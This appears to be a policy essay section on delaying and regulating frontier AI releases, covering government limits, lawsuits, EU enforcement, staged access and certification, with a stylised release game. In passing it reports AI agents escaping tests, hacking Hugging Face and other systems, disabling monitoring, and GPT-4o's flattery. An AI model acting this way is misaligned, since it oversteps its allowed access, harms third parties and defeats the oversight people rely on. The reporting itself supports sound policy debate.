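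### When the government asked for a delay

A government can hold a model back without an agreement between rivals. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to build a framework for vetting models before release. Officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, before that framework existed. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

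On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6 (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested the model, and the administration then lifted the limits (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). The general launch date was Thursday 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026), so most users waited about two weeks longer than the first customers.

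A two-week delay does users little harm, but it makes being first less valuable only if rivals face similar delays. Otherwise it gives them time to catch up. Anthropic did face restrictions that month, when the Department of Commerce barred foreigners from using its Mythos and Fable models. But these were different measures, and the government had not finished the standards that would have told companies what to expect. Altman said this was "not our preferred long-term model", according to Tom's Hardware. A rule that every developer faced and knew in advance would be fairer and more likely to change how long they plan to spend on testing.

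It is also unclear whether the delay made anyone safer. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. Limits on who may use a released model can't prevent an accident inside the developer's laboratory.

### Making developers pay for the harm

Lawsuits could make developers bear more of the harm. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He alleges that the company misled the public about safety and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls this a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the public. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable".

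OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards. At least eight states had already sued the company over ChatGPT, alleging among other things that the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Taking away profits would directly reduce the gain from being first, so it could deter early release even when the harm is hard to value. The court would still have to work out how much of OpenAI's income came from taking risks.

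Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Such an order would come before the worst harms, but it would also keep useful and fairly safe models from the public. The plaintiffs answer that the companies have no reliable way to control what they build.

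Both cases are at an early stage. Courts usually act late because someone has to be harmed, find out, and prove who caused it before a judge can award damages. A policyholder who loses a valid claim because the claims handler's chatbot invented a clause may never learn that the clause was false. If she does, the insurer may blame the developer, and the developer may say the handler should have checked. Some of the alleged harms are even harder to trace, because a person who became paranoid while using ChatGPT might have become ill anyway.

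The release game shows how much these problems weaken the threat of damages. Being first is still worth 30, so a firm waits only if early release adds more than 30 to its expected costs:

| Liability rule | Added cost of early release | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all harm | 40 | Wait |
| The firm pays for all harm, but only if it skipped the tests | 60 | Wait |
| The firm pays for all harm, but five years later, and can earn 10% interest a year on the money until then | 25 | Release early |
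| Victims can prove the cause in half of cases | 20 | Release early |
| An incident does harm worth 1,000, but the firm has only 100 to pay with | 20 | Release early |

Liability that depends on fault deters early release most strongly in this example. A firm that skipped the tests expects to pay 0.3 × 200 = 60, and one that ran them pays nothing. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei in favour of a rule of this kind. He thinks AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and that obeying AI legislation should not by itself protect them. But a court would have to decide which tests were reasonable for a technology that may have changed completely by the time of the trial.

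The limit on what a firm can pay matters most for disasters. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once the damages exceed its assets, a worse disaster costs it nothing extra. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

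Liability could also discourage developers from looking for faults. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company is safer if it never runs such studies, or never publishes them. But Bonta also blames OpenAI for a lack of transparency, so saying nothing carries legal risk too, and a law requiring tests and reports would remove the option of skipping them. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability should stay but is not enough alone.

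### Tests that can stop a launch

Better tests alone would not make the firm in the game wait, so developers need some other reason to run them and act on the results. In the United States, much of this is still voluntary. Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, along with limits on the pace of development. Swenson reports that the Democrats, who won control of Congress that month, have stressed the need to regulate AI.

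Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026).

The fine may be a weaker threat than exclusion from the European market. The lone early releaser in the game takes 80 of the market, and 3 per cent of that is 2.4, far less than the 20 needed to make it wait. The same percentage would cost a company like Google more, because it has a large turnover from other products. But a firm that the Commission kept off the European market would lose its gain from being first there.

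These powers are too new to have shown results. In December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts such testing outside the law. If they are right, European law has the same gap as the American limits on GPT-5.6.

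Under staged access, a developer lets a small group use a model first, so a fault reaches fewer people before the developer finds it. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected institutions so that they could prepare for models with its abilities. In June it released Fable 5, a version with built-in safeguards. Early access also gives users an advantage over their competitors, which is a reason to keep the first stage short and to choose participants who need time to strengthen their defences.

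Tests and stages matter little if a popular product can go ahead after failing them. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to block launches over serious behavioural problems. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that such a finding can stop a model users might have liked. But OpenAI wrote the rule and decided when to apply it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that outside auditors' work will likewise be "company-controlled" until companies' safety measures are settled and public. A regulator could require companies to send serious findings to someone whose income doesn't depend on the launch.

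Critics can fairly object that tests for known faults can miss new kinds, as OpenAI's missed the flattery in GPT-4o. Before GPT-5.6, the company used 700,000 hours of processor time to search for weaknesses (Fortune, 2026), yet within a month it had to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

But tests can be worth the wait even if they miss some problems. In the game, testing prevents two thirds of the expected harm, even though it leaves a one in ten chance of a serious incident. Embedded evaluators might also notice problems that nobody had written a test for, as some of OpenAI's own testers did with the GPT-4o update. The evaluators would need the power to delay the launch, which those testers lacked.

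Delaying a useful product keeps its benefits from users. Huamani and Chan quote Altman's remark that safety measures "have significant costs", which he thought worth accepting. Delay is easiest to justify for models that could help attackers or act without supervision, and hardest for a spelling assistant whose users can see and undo its mistakes. A sensible rule would base the length of testing on how much harm a product could do.

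### Showing users which product is safer

In the game, both firms would wait if more than a quarter of the early releaser's users later switched to a tested product. Certificates and published scores could encourage that switch. They have more experimental evidence than any other remedy, though none of it comes from real safety certificates. In the simulated market for AI systems, people who saw accuracy scores were much better at avoiding poor systems, whereas warnings above a chatbot did little to make people leave it. Regulators should therefore prefer a score that people can compare before they choose, perhaps in an app store, to a warning they see afterwards.

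Real users would probably respond less than the participants did, because many would have to give up saved prompts or an annual subscription. A score for harm to policyholders would probably also matter less to the claims handler than to her employer, and it would matter to the employer only if the employer had to pay for claims it wrongly refused. Published test results could help policyholders prove that the employer should pay, so disclosure may have more effect through courts and corporate buyers than through individual users.

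The strongest objection to certification is that a certificate can make people trust a system more than it deserves. In the simulated market, a third of the poor systems had high scores. A developer could train its model to do well on the test, or replace a certified model with one nobody has checked. Large companies can also afford certification more easily than small ones.

A certifier could reduce these problems by keeping its test questions secret, retesting systems after major updates, and charging small developers less. It should also publish how often a system fails and at which tasks, because users learn very little from a seal of approval alone. The experiment on driver-assistance systems suggests that a word such as "trustworthy" can still improve users' opinion of an AI.
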